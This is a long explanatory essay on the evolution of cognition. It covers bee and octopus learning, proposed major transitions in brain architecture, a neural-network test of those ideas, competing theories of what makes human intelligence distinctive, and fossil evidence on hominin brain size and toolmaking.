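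The demonstrator's method may explain how some observers learned. Some demonstrators pushed the blue tab, walked or flew round, and then pushed the red one. Others squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. All five successful learners were among the ten bees that had watched a demonstrator squeeze between the tabs. If the method made no difference, this would happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Observers often followed the demonstrator so closely that they made the same movements. They may therefore have learned a single action that ended in sugar, without having to connect two separate steps.

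Giurfa (2012) raises this kind of possibility in *Social Learning in Insects*, where he argues that the critical question is how insects achieve such feats, and whether simple associations are enough. Great tits solved a different two-step box by learning the parts separately and combining them, which is a more flexible method because an animal can reuse the parts in other combinations. The bumblebees never faced a box with new tabs or a different order of steps, so nobody knows whether they could transfer what they had learned.

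Octopuses and bumblebees both learned the last step of a task first. The octopuses learned to open the container, and the bees being trained as demonstrators learned to push the red tab. The octopuses then learned an unrewarded earlier step without help, but the bees did not. Octopuses may have a more general ability to learn sequences, or their sequence may have been easier, since an octopus kept hold of the food container throughout while a bee had to turn away from visible sugar and push something else.

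### Missing abilities and missing tests

The table shows which abilities researchers have found in each lineage. "Never tested" means that there seems to be no published experiment.

| Lineage | Waits about a minute for better food | Learns an unrewarded first step without a demonstrator | Opens a puzzle box after watching another animal | Matches items by sameness | Recalls whether it saw or smelled an item |
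|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apes | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Never tested |
| Crow family | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Never tested |
| Parrots | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Never tested |
| Octopuses | Never tested | Shown | Shown | Never tested | Never tested |
| Cuttlefish | Shown | Never tested | Never tested | Never tested | Shown |
| Bees | Never tested | Tested and not found | Shown | Shown | Never tested |

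Every gap in the octopus and cuttlefish rows of the table marks an experiment no one has done, so the two animals' sets of abilities may differ less than they appear to. The same is true of 11 of the 12 gaps in the whole table. People easily mistake such gaps for inability. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, mention that researchers assume ferrets can't recognise themselves in a mirror or understand other ferrets' intentions, although no one has tested this rigorously.

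A failed test can be misleading too. Octopuses failed to learn to pull a lever for food, a standard task for rats and pigeons, but an octopus tends to wrench at anything it can grip and may break the apparatus or lose interest in it. Tests in which an animal must steer food past a trap with a stick don't suit octopuses either, because their arms are so flexible. Octopuses can also tell some shapes apart by sight but not by touch, so a test by touch alone would wrongly suggest that they can't distinguish those shapes.

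Failing a test is weaker evidence that a species lacks an ability when animals with the ability would often fail too. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a species has some ability, and that animals without it always fail. If animals with the ability pass 90 per cent of the time, one failure lowers that chance to 9 per cent. If they pass only 20 per cent of the time because the test suits their bodies badly, one failure lowers it only to 44 per cent.

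The bumblebees' failure with the two-step box is therefore unusually good evidence of a limit. Neither their bodies nor a lack of appetite can easily explain it, because bumblebees can push tabs, several had opened the one-step box unaided, and the bees in the failed test kept drinking from boxes that were already open. But those bees soon lost interest in the closed boxes, so a lack of persistence may be part of the limit. Bridges and colleagues also concede that one bee in a million might open the two-step box alone.

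A "Shown" result can be just as misleading, since two lineages may pass the same test in different ways. A cuttlefish may wait because it is an ambush hunter, and a chimpanzee because it can weigh a future meal against a present one. Varying the task would help to distinguish these explanations. If cuttlefish patience is part of hunting, cuttlefish should be less patient when the reward is a hiding place instead of prey, whereas a general capacity for self-control should work for both rewards.

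### Separate abilities without dates

Bumblebees provide the clearest evidence on whether intelligence is made up of separate abilities. They can learn from a demonstrator a sequence that they apparently can't discover alone, so an animal can learn socially without being able to work out such sequences independently. Octopuses solve problems flexibly without a rich social life. Both findings count against a single capacity that supplies every ability at once, but they are compatible with a widespread ability to learn associations, to which different lineages have added different skills. The evidence on cuttlefish is too incomplete to add much, though it does show that patience can evolve in a short-lived animal.

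This evidence doesn't show when the abilities evolved. The loss of the shell has a rough date, but octopuses could have become good at problem solving in one burst 200 million years ago or gradually since then, and Richter's seven animals would behave the same way today either way. Researchers can't yet place these abilities on a family tree, as Basava and colleagues did with brain size, because nobody has run any of the tests in the table on most of the 79 cephalopods in that study.

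## Changes in brain architecture that open up new abilities

Bees, octopuses and crows differ in what they can do and in how information moves through their brains. A change in this wiring might make a whole group of abilities possible for a lineage, even if the animals then acquire them one at a time over millions of years. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) proposes five such changes. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded the work, presents the idea as an alternative to two familiar explanations of animal intelligence, one that it is simple learning limited by brain size and body type, and the other that it is a collection of purpose-built modules.

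The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea of a major transition in 1995 to describe the history of life. One of their examples is the origin of chromosomes. Linked genes may have spread simply because offspring then inherited sets of genes that worked well together, but the linkage also allowed later organisms to evolve large networks of genes. Barron and colleagues apply the same reasoning to brains. For them, a major transition in cognition is a change in computational architecture, meaning the operations, memory and routes for information available to a brain.

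### Five architectures

A hydra, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, has a decentralised nervous system, a net of neurons without a brain. Its behaviour depends on local exchanges between sense cells and the cells that move the body. The net carries signals faster and further than chemicals can diffuse. In the hydra it has divided into three separate networks, one that makes the animal thinner, one that contracts it into a ball, and one that stretches it in response to light. Animals with nerve nets can get used to a harmless stimulus or become more sensitive to a harmful one, and sea anemones can form simple associations. But nerve nets are poor at combining information from different senses.

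Flatworms and nematodes have a centralised nervous system. Their sense organs send information to a brain in the head, which sends commands to the body, and information flows mostly in that direction. Because the brain receives input from different senses, these worms can learn about combinations of cues, generalise from one cue to another, and learn what a cue means in a particular context. But the brain is also a bottleneck, and damage to it can be catastrophic.

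In an insect's brain, information also flows backwards, which makes the architecture recurrent. Loops connect the regions that process the senses with those that prepare movements, so later stages of processing can influence earlier ones. A signal can keep circulating after the stimulus has gone, which gives the insect a form of working memory. The insect can then connect events separated in time and learn simple abstract relations, such as whether two stimuli are the same, as honeybees do in matching tasks. It can also cancel out the effect of its own movements on what it sees. However, recurrent networks need more training before they work well.

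Vertebrates and cephalopods have what Barron and colleagues call a laminated architecture, in which several looped subsystems work on the same information in parallel and influence one another. Birds qualify as well as mammals, because the term doesn't refer to visible layers. In mammals, loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain) select goals, while loops between the cortex and the cerebellum refine the movements needed to reach them. As an animal practises a movement, control shifts partly from the cortex to the cerebellum. Laminated brains can predict the consequences of an action over several timescales at once. However, two processes that need the same information at the same time can interfere with each other, which limits multitasking.

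Humans are the only example of the reflective architecture. A reflective brain can represent its own flow of information and alter it to suit the task, much as a computer program might rewrite its own code. A person can therefore learn a better way to approach a problem as well as its solution. Barron and colleagues connect this ability with language and culture, but they don't say which came first. They also don't identify a drawback specific to reflection, though they point out that the human brain makes up 2 per cent of body mass and uses 20 per cent of the body's daily energy.

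These categories are very broad. Even goldfish have laminated brains, so lamination can't explain why crows and apes stand out. Neither can the sensory circuits that chickens and mice both have. The scheme is more useful for comparing distantly related animals. For example, the difference between a laminated and a recurrent brain might help explain why octopuses learned an unrewarded first step on their own and bumblebees did not, although the two tasks were very different.

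### Savings first, abilities later

Barron and colleagues propose that each new brain architecture spread because it did the existing work more efficiently. This avoids two problems. Natural selection can't favour an architecture because it will be useful to distant descendants. And if an architecture spread because it gave animals a valuable new ability straight away, ordinary natural selection would explain it, and the idea of a transition would add nothing.

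Centralisation reduces the number of connections a body needs. Ten parts need 45 links if each connects directly to every other, but only ten if they all connect to a hub. An eleventh part would add ten links without the hub and one with it. Loops reduce the number of neurons needed. To perform the same operation five times in a row, a brain without loops needs five sets of neurons, whereas a brain with a loop can reuse one set. Going round the loop takes time, but an animal may survive a short delay more easily than the constant need for energy to feed extra neurons.

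Immediately after such a change, the animals might behave exactly as their ancestors did. The new abilities come later, when descendants evolve ways to run the loop for longer or to use the circulating signal as a memory. Lamination also helps, because when several pathways contribute to the same job, one can take on a new function while the others keep the old one. Once a lineage depends on abilities that only the new architecture supports, it is unlikely to return to the old one. Barron and colleagues conclude that "Major transitions do not need to be sudden, or inevitable, or dramatic."

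On this account, a test of behaviour could miss a transition while it was happening, and the resulting abilities might still accumulate gradually. But the account is speculative. Brains don't fossilise, so Barron and colleagues offer it as an explanation of how the transitions could have happened. They explain the savings in detail only for nerve nets, central brains and loops. They say much less about what lamination and reflection originally saved, although the animals that solve problems most flexibly have these architectures.

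### Learning as the driving force

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka define transitions by what animals can learn. Their *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition* (2021) lists five: learning in the first animals with neurons, simple associative learning, unlimited associative learning, imagination (which lets an animal plan by choosing among imagined events), and human symbols and culture.

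Unlimited associative learning is the most relevant of these to crows, octopuses and bees. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, give it five features. The animal can:

- learn about a combination of features, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular smell;
- learn about things it has never met before;
- attach one learned cue to another, and so build long chains;
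- connect a cue with an outcome that comes after a gap;
- quickly revise its estimate of how good or bad something is.

Birch and colleagues argue that these features depend on one another in natural conditions. To tell two patterns apart, for example, an animal has to keep one in mind while it examines the other, and it needs a similar memory to connect a cue with a delayed outcome. If so, a lineage would tend to gain all five features together. But experimenters have studied them separately, and rats, pigeons and goldfish have shown several of them in different experiments. In honeybees and fruit flies, the evidence for learning about combinations comes from sight and the evidence for chains comes from smell, so two narrower mechanisms could be responsible.

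Birch and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that unlimited associative learning evolved three times, in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. (They are interested in it mainly as a sign of consciousness, which is a separate question.) The conjecture doesn't match the five architectures neatly, because bees and vertebrates would share the same kind of learning even though their brains belong to different categories.

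The two accounts also differ over what came first. Ginsburg and Jablonka explain their approach in the MIT Press Reader's *How Did Consciousness Evolve?*, which describes changes in behaviour as often preceding genetic changes. An animal with an old type of brain might learn something new and useful, but only with difficulty. Selection would then favour any brain change that made this learning easier, so brain and ability would improve together. If Barron, Halina and Klein are right, however, a new architecture could exist for a very long time before its effects became visible.

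Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, asks whether Ginsburg and Jablonka explain brain structures by benefits that came only later. He says this depends on timing, because even a primitive form of the new learning could have been useful immediately. He regards the two accounts as complementary, which is reasonable because brain structure and learning can each influence the other's evolution. Some evidence could still favour one account over the other. For example, finding a group of animals with recurrent brains but only the simplest associative learning would suggest that architecture can change well before learning does.

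### Coordination before neurons

Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, starts before nervous systems evolved. A sponge has no neurons or muscle cells, but it can "sneeze" by contracting its whole body. Its cells pass chemical signals to their neighbours, and the contraction spreads slowly. Nejad Kourki calls this collective coordination and describes its origin as "transition zero".

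Coordination became specialised when it became the main function of some cells, such as neurons and hormone-producing cells. These two types act on different timescales. In a frightened vertebrate, nerves start the response within milliseconds to seconds, while hormones may act for hours. Later, these cells joined together into nerve cords, brains and glands, a stage Nejad Kourki calls integrated coordination. At each stage, the body could already coordinate itself, and new structures made coordination faster or more efficient. This supports the idea that a structural change can begin as an improvement to an old function.

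Nejad Kourki matches specialised coordination with the first nerve nets and integrated coordination with the first central nervous systems. Loops, lamination and reflection have no match because they don't necessarily involve new tissues or organs. Even where the accounts overlap, they sometimes classify animals differently. Barron, Halina and Klein use a flatworm as their example of a centralised nervous system, whereas Nejad Kourki counts flatworms among the animals whose nervous systems lack considerable integration. The boundary between two stages evidently depends on which features a researcher considers most important.

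### A list made with hindsight

Earlier lists of the major steps in the evolution of minds tend to favor the steps that led to humans, a tendency Barron and colleagues criticize. One such list is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "tower", whose levels are, in ascending order, creatures that adapt only by natural selection, creatures that learn by trial and error, creatures that model the world internally, and creatures with language. In *Towers and Trees*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) adds a level between the first two for creatures that learn associations without trial and error, though he questions whether it belongs there. Bennett (2024), whose milestones begin with the earliest animals that had a left and a right side, warns that he is tracing only the human lineage. Other animals may have reached the same abilities by another route.

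Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's original list has a similar problem. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* describes the objection that its eight transitions don't form a single category. In most of them, organisms that once reproduced independently became parts of a larger unit, but this didn't happen in the origin of human language.

Barron, Halina and Klein have a better defence than most, because they define transitions by brain structure and describe the result as a tree with no animal at the top. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and a small, short-lived animal has little use for much flexibility. But hindsight still affects which structural changes they count as major transitions. Suppose two worm lineages evolved identical loops and one soon died out. Only the survivor's descendants could show what the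 loops made possible, so only its loops would look like a major transition. The reflective architecture is also known only in humans, the same species that drew up the list.

Researchers with other interests find different turning points. *A multi trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* emphasises combinations of traits, and singles out sharp eyes and laminated visual regions because they greatly increased both the demands on the brain and its computing power. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, instead propose that advanced abilities could evolve gradually, through many small adjustments to basic learning mechanisms. They argue that selection adjusts these mechanisms, particularly chunking (combining separate elements into larger units), to each species' environment.

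One way to avoid relying on hindsight is to find an independent reason why an architecture should make new abilities possible. Klein and Barron (2024) look for such a reason in computer science in *Comparing cognition across major transitions using the hierarchy of formal automata*. Formal automata are abstract machines, ranked by which patterns they can recognise. For instance, a machine that can count recognises patterns that a machine restricted to comparing neighbouring letters can't. A change in wiring that moved a brain up this ranking would be important regardless of what later happened to its lineage.

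### Testing the idea on artificial networks

Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*, tested this on artificial neural networks. They invented grammars in seven classes of increasing complexity, and used each grammar to produce 500 strings that obeyed its rules and 500 that broke them. Every string had 12 letters drawn from a six-letter alphabet. A network trained on most of the strings and then judged whether each of the rest obeyed the rules, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

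The team built 800 networks with 32 to 512 neurons in one to three layers. A feed-forward network received the whole string at once. A recurrent network received it through a window 1 to 12 letters wide, which moved one letter at a time, and carried information forward from each position. Some recurrent networks had gates, which control how much earlier information the network keeps and make the network easier to train. In the laminated versions, two separate channels processed the information and joined only at the final layer.

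The table gives the percentage of strings judged correctly, as estimated by a statistical model that adjusts for the number of neurons and layers, among other things. The last column is the gated networks' score minus the feed-forward networks' score.

| Grammar | What the rules concern | Feed-forward | Recurrent, no gates | Recurrent, gated | Gated lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly local | Which short sequences may occur | 96.49 | 95.52 | 97.81 | 1.32 |
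| Locally testable | Which short sequences must occur | 91.20 | 88.12 | 93.20 | 2.00 |
| Threshold testable | How many times they occur | 92.53 | 89.16 | 93.74 | 1.21 |
| Threshold testable with order | Their number and order | 92.72 | 90.33 | 93.38 | 0.66 |
| Monadic second-order | Whether the number of repeats is a multiple of two or three | 86.83 | 87.11 | 89.63 | 2.80 |
| Context-free | How the two halves of the string correspond | 92.53 | 91.59 | 95.46 | 2.93 |
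| Context-sensitive | How the three thirds correspond | 92.77 | 93.23 | 96.50 | 3.73 |

The gated networks did best on every grammar, and their lead was largest on the three most complex ones. Recurrent networks without gates did worse than feed-forward networks on five of the seven. (The paper prints the differences on the monadic second-order and context-sensitive grammars as negative, but its percentages put the recurrent networks slightly ahead on both.) Loops were a disadvantage on most grammars until gates made them easier to train, which Voudouris and colleagues compare to the barrier a lineage has to cross during a transition.

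Lamination had no general benefit. Its effect ranged from a gain of 0.15 points on the locally testable grammar to a loss of 0.54 on the context-sensitive one. The paper prints a laminated score of 83.23 on the context-free grammar, against 93.59 for ordinary networks, but gives the difference as only 0.36 points, so the laminated score was presumably 93.23. Lamination raised scores by 0.08 points in feed-forward networks, but lowered them by 0.86 in recurrent networks without gates and by 0.07 in gated ones.

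This is weak evidence against lamination in animals. In the laminated architecture that Barron, Halina and Klein describe, subsystems influence one another as they work, whereas the artificial channels did not interact until the end. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that lamination needs an additional mechanism to coordinate the channels, and that its benefits may appear only on other tasks.

### Whether the gaps amount to a transition

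A lead of 0.66 to 3.73 points doesn't look like a transition. The feed-forward networks already judged almost 93 per cent of the context-sensitive strings correctly, so recurrence improved an existing ability. Small differences can matter when errors accumulate, as they did for the hypothetical parrots opening nuts. At these accuracies, the feed-forward networks would get ten independent judgements in a row right 47 per cent of the time, and the gated networks 70 per cent. But that would be a threshold effect produced by the task, not by a new kind of ability.

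The claim that recurrence helps most with complex grammars also depends on how its advantage is measured. Gated networks made 52 per cent fewer errors than feed-forward networks on the context-sensitive grammar, 39 per cent fewer on the context-free one, and 38 per cent fewer on the strictly local one, the simplest. Part of this advantage may come from extra adjustable connections rather than from loops, because gates need their own connections, which gave gated networks more than feed-forward networks with the same number of neurons.

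The short strings make the experiment a poor test of the theory. Context-free and context-sensitive grammars are supposed to be hard because longer strings require more memory. When strings have only 12 letters, a network can take a shortcut. In the context-sensitive strings, the first letter determines which letters may come fifth, the second determines which may come sixth, and so on. A network with a window of five letters can therefore compare the two ends of the window, move along by one letter and repeat. Recurrent networks did best on this grammar with exactly that window size, which suggests that they relied largely on the window for what the theory says requires memory.

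Voudouris and colleagues also call the change a transition because recurrent networks can take in a string either whole or piece by piece, while feed-forward networks can only take it in whole. This is a difference in kind, but the team built it into the networks, so they could not have discovered it by training them. It would be more informative to test the networks on longer strings than those used in training. If feed-forward networks performed at chance while recurrent networks still succeeded, it would be much easier to justify calling the change a transition.

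Even that result would not test the evolutionary claim that loops first spread because they saved energy and only later allowed descendants to evolve new abilities. These networks learned but did not evolve. The team also compared the scores of networks of the same size. To test whether loops save energy, it would have to compare how many neurons and connections each type of network needs to reach the same score. To test whether loops later lead to new abilities, it would have to let populations of networks evolve.

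It is also unclear how closely the ranking of grammars corresponds to types of brain. *How (not) to Talk to a Plant* uses the same ranking to analyse the Venus flytrap, which has no neurons but counts touches before it closes its trap. Modelling this behaviour takes a machine that can handle threshold-testable grammars, two levels above the simplest class in the experiment.

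## What made human intelligence different

Barron, Halina and Klein attribute the reflective architecture only to humans, and we can't tell from a single case what produced it. Some researchers explain human intelligence by a new ability that no other animal has, and others by a larger amount of something that all animals have. A third group points to culture, because people who learn from one another don't have to start from nothing in each generation.

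### A single new ability

The most ambitious proposal is that the new ability is a form of relational reasoning. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) accept that many animals learn relations they can perceive, such as whether two objects look alike, but argue that only humans reason about relations between relations. Preschool children, for example, understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although birds don't look like dogs or nests like doghouses. Penn and colleagues think this ability contributes to language, causal reasoning, culture and the understanding of other minds, so its absence in other animals would explain why they differ from humans in nearly every area.

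Some animals pass tests that seem to require comparing relations. In relational matching, an animal shown the pair AA has to choose BB over CD, and one shown EF has to choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons and pigeons have all passed some version of this test. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass just by choosing the pair that looks about as varied as the one it was shown.

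Entropy is a measure of this variety. A display of identical icons has an entropy of 0 bits, however many icons it contains. Two different icons have 1 bit, and sixteen have 4. If animals judge variety, cutting the display from 16 icons to two should make "different" displays harder to distinguish from "same" ones, while "same" displays should stay as easy as before. Joël Fagot and colleagues made this change in 2001, after training two baboons and two people with 16 icons. It hardly affected the people. The baboons did as well as before on "same" trials but fell to chance on "different" ones.

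This is the best evidence for the theory, because the theory explains which errors the baboons made. But there were only two baboons, and their training had required only a judgement of variety. The result shows how they solved that task, but not that they couldn't have solved it another way. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might reason about relations better if they had the early experiences that prepare children for it, though nobody yet knows what those experiences are.

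Language and shared intention are the main alternatives to relational reasoning as explanations of what made human intelligence different. Attempts to teach language to apes illustrate the case for language. The longest recorded utterance of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who learned signs, was a 16-word request for an orange that used only five different words. *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021) contrasts this with two-year-old children, who produce grammatical sentences on many topics. Shared intention is the ability and motivation to pursue a goal with someone else. Five-year-olds keep working on a joint task until both partners have their reward, whereas apes stop once they have their own. From about 12 months, children also point things out to help other people, which apes don't seem to do for one another.

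These theories can't all be right about which ability was decisive, and each explains its own area best. It isn't obvious why skill with grammar would make people good with tools, or why a wish to cooperate would help them with geometry. Laland and Seed reviewed the main candidates and concluded that no single trait explains human performance. When researchers break an ability such as language into parts, they find those parts in some form in other animals. Songbirds learn their songs, for instance, and gorillas prepare prickly plants with movements organised in several layers.

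### More capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, reject "silver bullet" explanations of human intelligence. They propose that humans can store more information than other animals and pass more of it per second between systems such as memory, attention and learning, and that this explains human intelligence without any new kind of mechanism. They argue that better tool use or social reasoning would be of little benefit unless the rest of the mind could receive the results, so their theory concerns how well these systems are integrated as well as how much information they can hold.

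The first of their three predictions is that other animals should partly succeed at supposedly human skills. In one experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchins learned from others how to solve the first two stages of a puzzle box, but only children aged three to four solved all three. Crows and monkeys pass simple tests of relational matching. Chimpanzees do better at harder ones if they have learned tokens for "same" and "different", just as young children do better if they have words for the relation. A bonobo who grew up with a keyboard of symbols could distinguish a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water, but he had trouble with requests that named two objects at once.

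The prediction holds, but it is a weak test because Penn and colleagues also expect animals to have partial success, through shortcuts such as judging variety. The symbols are a bigger problem for their view. If a plastic token helps a chimpanzee compare relations, some of the apparent difference in brains may be a difference in external tools, a possibility Lupyan (2008) raises in the title of *Taking symbols for granted*.

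The second prediction is that humans should do better even at basic learning and memory. In oddity learning, an animal has to pick the odd one out of three objects. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy and chimpanzees took 2,208. Children aged three to five took 203 on average, and six-year-olds took 96. In another test, pigeons' memories faded about three times as fast as monkeys', and monkeys' about three times as fast as people's.

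These differences are large, although a six-year-old has had years of practice at games with rules. Other comparisons are closer. After a year of practice, chimpanzees remembered the positions of five numerals flashed on a screen about as well as people did. With six numerals, chimpanzees scored 65 per cent and people 80. Laland and Seed find little evidence so far that humans are vastly better at general-purpose thinking, but they add that few experiments have compared people and animals directly.

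### The ABAB threshold

The third prediction is that a small increase in capacity can produce a new kind of ability. Cantlon and Piantadosi illustrate it with the pattern ABAB. A learner that can remember only AB or ABA has no evidence that AB repeats. If it can remember a fourth item, it can see that AB has occurred twice.

Suppose an experimenter asks animals to tell ABAB from sequences that differ from it in one place. An animal that can hold only three items always loses one. If it loses the last item, it cannot tell ABAB from ABAA, and if it loses the first, it cannot tell ABAB from BBAB. It can only guess between such pairs, so it scores 50 per cent. An animal that can hold all four items scores 100 per cent. This is a threshold effect, because a memory only a third larger turns failure into success. An earlier increase from two items to three would not have improved the animal's score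 on these pairs.

The jump becomes a slope if memory varies from trial to trial. An animal that holds four items on 10 per cent of trials, and three on the rest, scores 55 per cent. If the share of trials on which it holds four rises steadily to 90 per cent, its score rises steadily to 95 per cent. The threshold also depends on the animal's method. An animal that compared each item with the one two places back, and remembered only whether any comparison had failed, would never need to hold more than three items at once.

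Cantlon and Piantadosi tested the idea more generally with a computer model that searches for short rules. For the sequence ABBABBABB, one such rule is "repeat ABB three times". The model has found a pattern if the rule is shorter than the sequence. For very short sequences, no rule was shorter, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. Rules began to save space once the model could remember more than four or five items. The exact number depends on which operations the model starts with, because a learner with a shorter way to express "repeat" would need less memory before rules helped.

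They also cite a proof that computers whose memory grows very slowly with input length can recognise only patterns that a fixed-memory machine could. But three-item and four-item memories are both fixed, so the proof doesn't support a threshold between them.

Evidence from children is more helpful. In a false-belief task, a child has to predict that someone will look for an object where that person wrongly thinks it is. Among children aged three to five, the ability to combine several relations explained 80 per cent of the age-related variance in false-belief scores, even though that ability was measured on problems that have nothing to do with minds. This is what we would expect if a shared capacity limited both skills. The timing is less clear. Cantlon and Piantadosi say children acquire four-item rules between the ages of three and five, but they also cite work that puts the ability to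 handle four-part relations at age 11.

Chimpanzees are the main difficulty, because if they can remember five numerals, a threshold at four should not stop them. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that remembering four positions is easier than relating four things to one another. This is surely true, but it makes the capacity to handle relations the important quantity, which moves their theory closer to the one that Penn and colleagues defend. A direct measure of capacity would help separate the two theories, but Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that one is hard to devise.

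### Culture

A larger general capacity should help children with objects as much as with people. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this by giving a battery of 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were far too young for school. Other researchers later adapted the battery for monkeys and ravens. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

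| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Reading minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues found that children and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks, but that the children did twice as well on social ones. They concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to acquire the rest of human intelligence from the people around them.

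The children's lead on the social tasks shrinks from 38 points to 20 without social learning, which consisted of three trials in which the subject watched someone solve a problem. The tie on causality depends on a single trial, in which the subject had to rake in a reward with a stick. Chimpanzees succeeded 74 per cent of the time and children 23 per cent. On the other three causality tasks, which involved choosing correctly before acting, the children averaged 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the human speciality might therefore be an understanding of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts, which is close to the view of Penn and colleagues.

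Another problem is that the study compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average, and mostly much more mature. Cantlon and Piantadosi believe that human capacity grows quickly after the age of three, and a tie at two and a half is no evidence against that. They explain the social gap by arguing that social learning needs more capacity than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with the demonstrator. This is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to test, since either a social gap or a general one would fit.

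The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the best-known argument that culture matters more than individual cleverness. As Laland and Seed summarise it, people survive on know-how about food and tools that their societies have accumulated over centuries. European explorers lost in unfamiliar places often died because they lacked local knowledge. Their brains were as good as the local people's, so individual intelligence can't explain why the local people survived. People also tend to understand their own tools poorly, and often invent false explanations of how they work.

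Cumulative culture is knowledge that improves over generations beyond what one individual could invent. It requires accurate copying. In a simple model, a community adds one technique per generation and passes on each existing technique with a fixed probability. The number of techniques levels off at 1 divided by the probability of losing each one. A community that passes on each technique 50 per cent of the time ends up with two. At 90 per cent it has ten, and at 99 per cent it has a hundred. A community that improved from 90 to 99 per cent would get halfway from ten techniques to a hundred in 69 generations, or less than 2,000 years, without anyone becoming more inventive.

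Laland and Seed attribute the accuracy of human copying to faithful imitation, teaching and language. They report that success in a puzzle-box experiment was strongly correlated with how much imitation, teaching and spoken instruction took place. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite apparently the same experiment as evidence for the capacity theory. The experiment can't settle which theory is right, because better copying might itself depend on greater capacity.

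Culture alone can't explain why apes don't benefit from it as humans do. In one study, a child and a bonobo both learned to use a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing from about age two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 to 3.2 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.2. The child's brain must already have been different in some way, though culture may explain how a modest difference between the species became an enormous one.

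Laland and Seed favour a combined explanation, in which human abilities are unusually strong in many areas and reinforce one another as a child grows up. Language makes teaching easier, for example, and teaching improves tool use. This extends mutualism to the differences between humans and other species. It would allow a large human advantage without a large change in any one ability.

### Brains and tools over time

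Hominins are the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. The earliest had brains of around 350 millilitres, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, and *Homo sapiens* reached an average of 1,499 in the late Palaeolithic. Researchers disagree about whether the increase was gradual or happened in steps, partly because "in steps" can mean either short bursts of growth when new species formed or long periods of growth separated by long periods without it.

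*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence against bursts of brain growth when new species arose. The researchers analysed 285 skulls and repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible ages, body weights and family trees. Brains grew relative to body size within species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. The number of times a lineage had split made no significant difference. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) describes another analysis, which attributes 64 to 88 per cent of the trend to growth within lineages, depending on how many species one recognises.

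Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, instead finds long phases in which brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. This pattern is compatible with growth within species, since a species can also go through periods of little change. Even the shorter phase of growth lasted 500,000 years, or about 20,000 generations, and the typical change from one generation to the next was about the same as biologists measure in living animals.

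*Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, 2026) compares the shapes and sizes of 87 fossil and recent skulls with the predictions of six models of evolution. In the lineage leading to *Homo sapiens*, the braincase became taller and broader. Random drift received 96 per cent of the statistical support as an explanation, and steady selection in one direction received less than 4 per cent. The best model of braincase size was fluctuation around a stable value. But the analysis reduces the lineage to six successive groups, and with so few points a complicated model has little chance of outperforming a simple one. It also doesn't measure brain size relative to the body. The results are a reason to doubt that constant selection for intelligence enlarged the brain, but they are weak evidence about how fast it grew.

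Brain size may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until some 50,000 years ago, was about a metre tall and had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, smaller than a gorilla's. Yet it made sophisticated tools, as *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes.

Stone tools are more direct evidence of what hominins could do. Archaeologists can count the steps needed to make a tool. Ben‐Dor and Barkai report that this count barely changed until roughly 600,000 years ago and has risen since. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault, who compiled a 3.3-million-year record of stone toolmaking, interpret the rise as the beginning of cumulative culture, because the methods had become too complicated for one person to invent.

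The date of 600,000 years ago depends on how much one person could invent. Researchers can test this by asking volunteers who know nothing about stone tools to make some, but modern volunteers may well be more inventive than *Homo erectus* was. If so, tools became too complex for one person to invent earlier than that date. Knowledge about plants, wood or hunting could also have accumulated earlier without leaving a trace. Other measures of technology changed differently over time. The length of cutting edge that toolmakers got from a given weight of stone, for example, rose sharply between the earliest industries and the Middle Palaeolithic, then levelled off.

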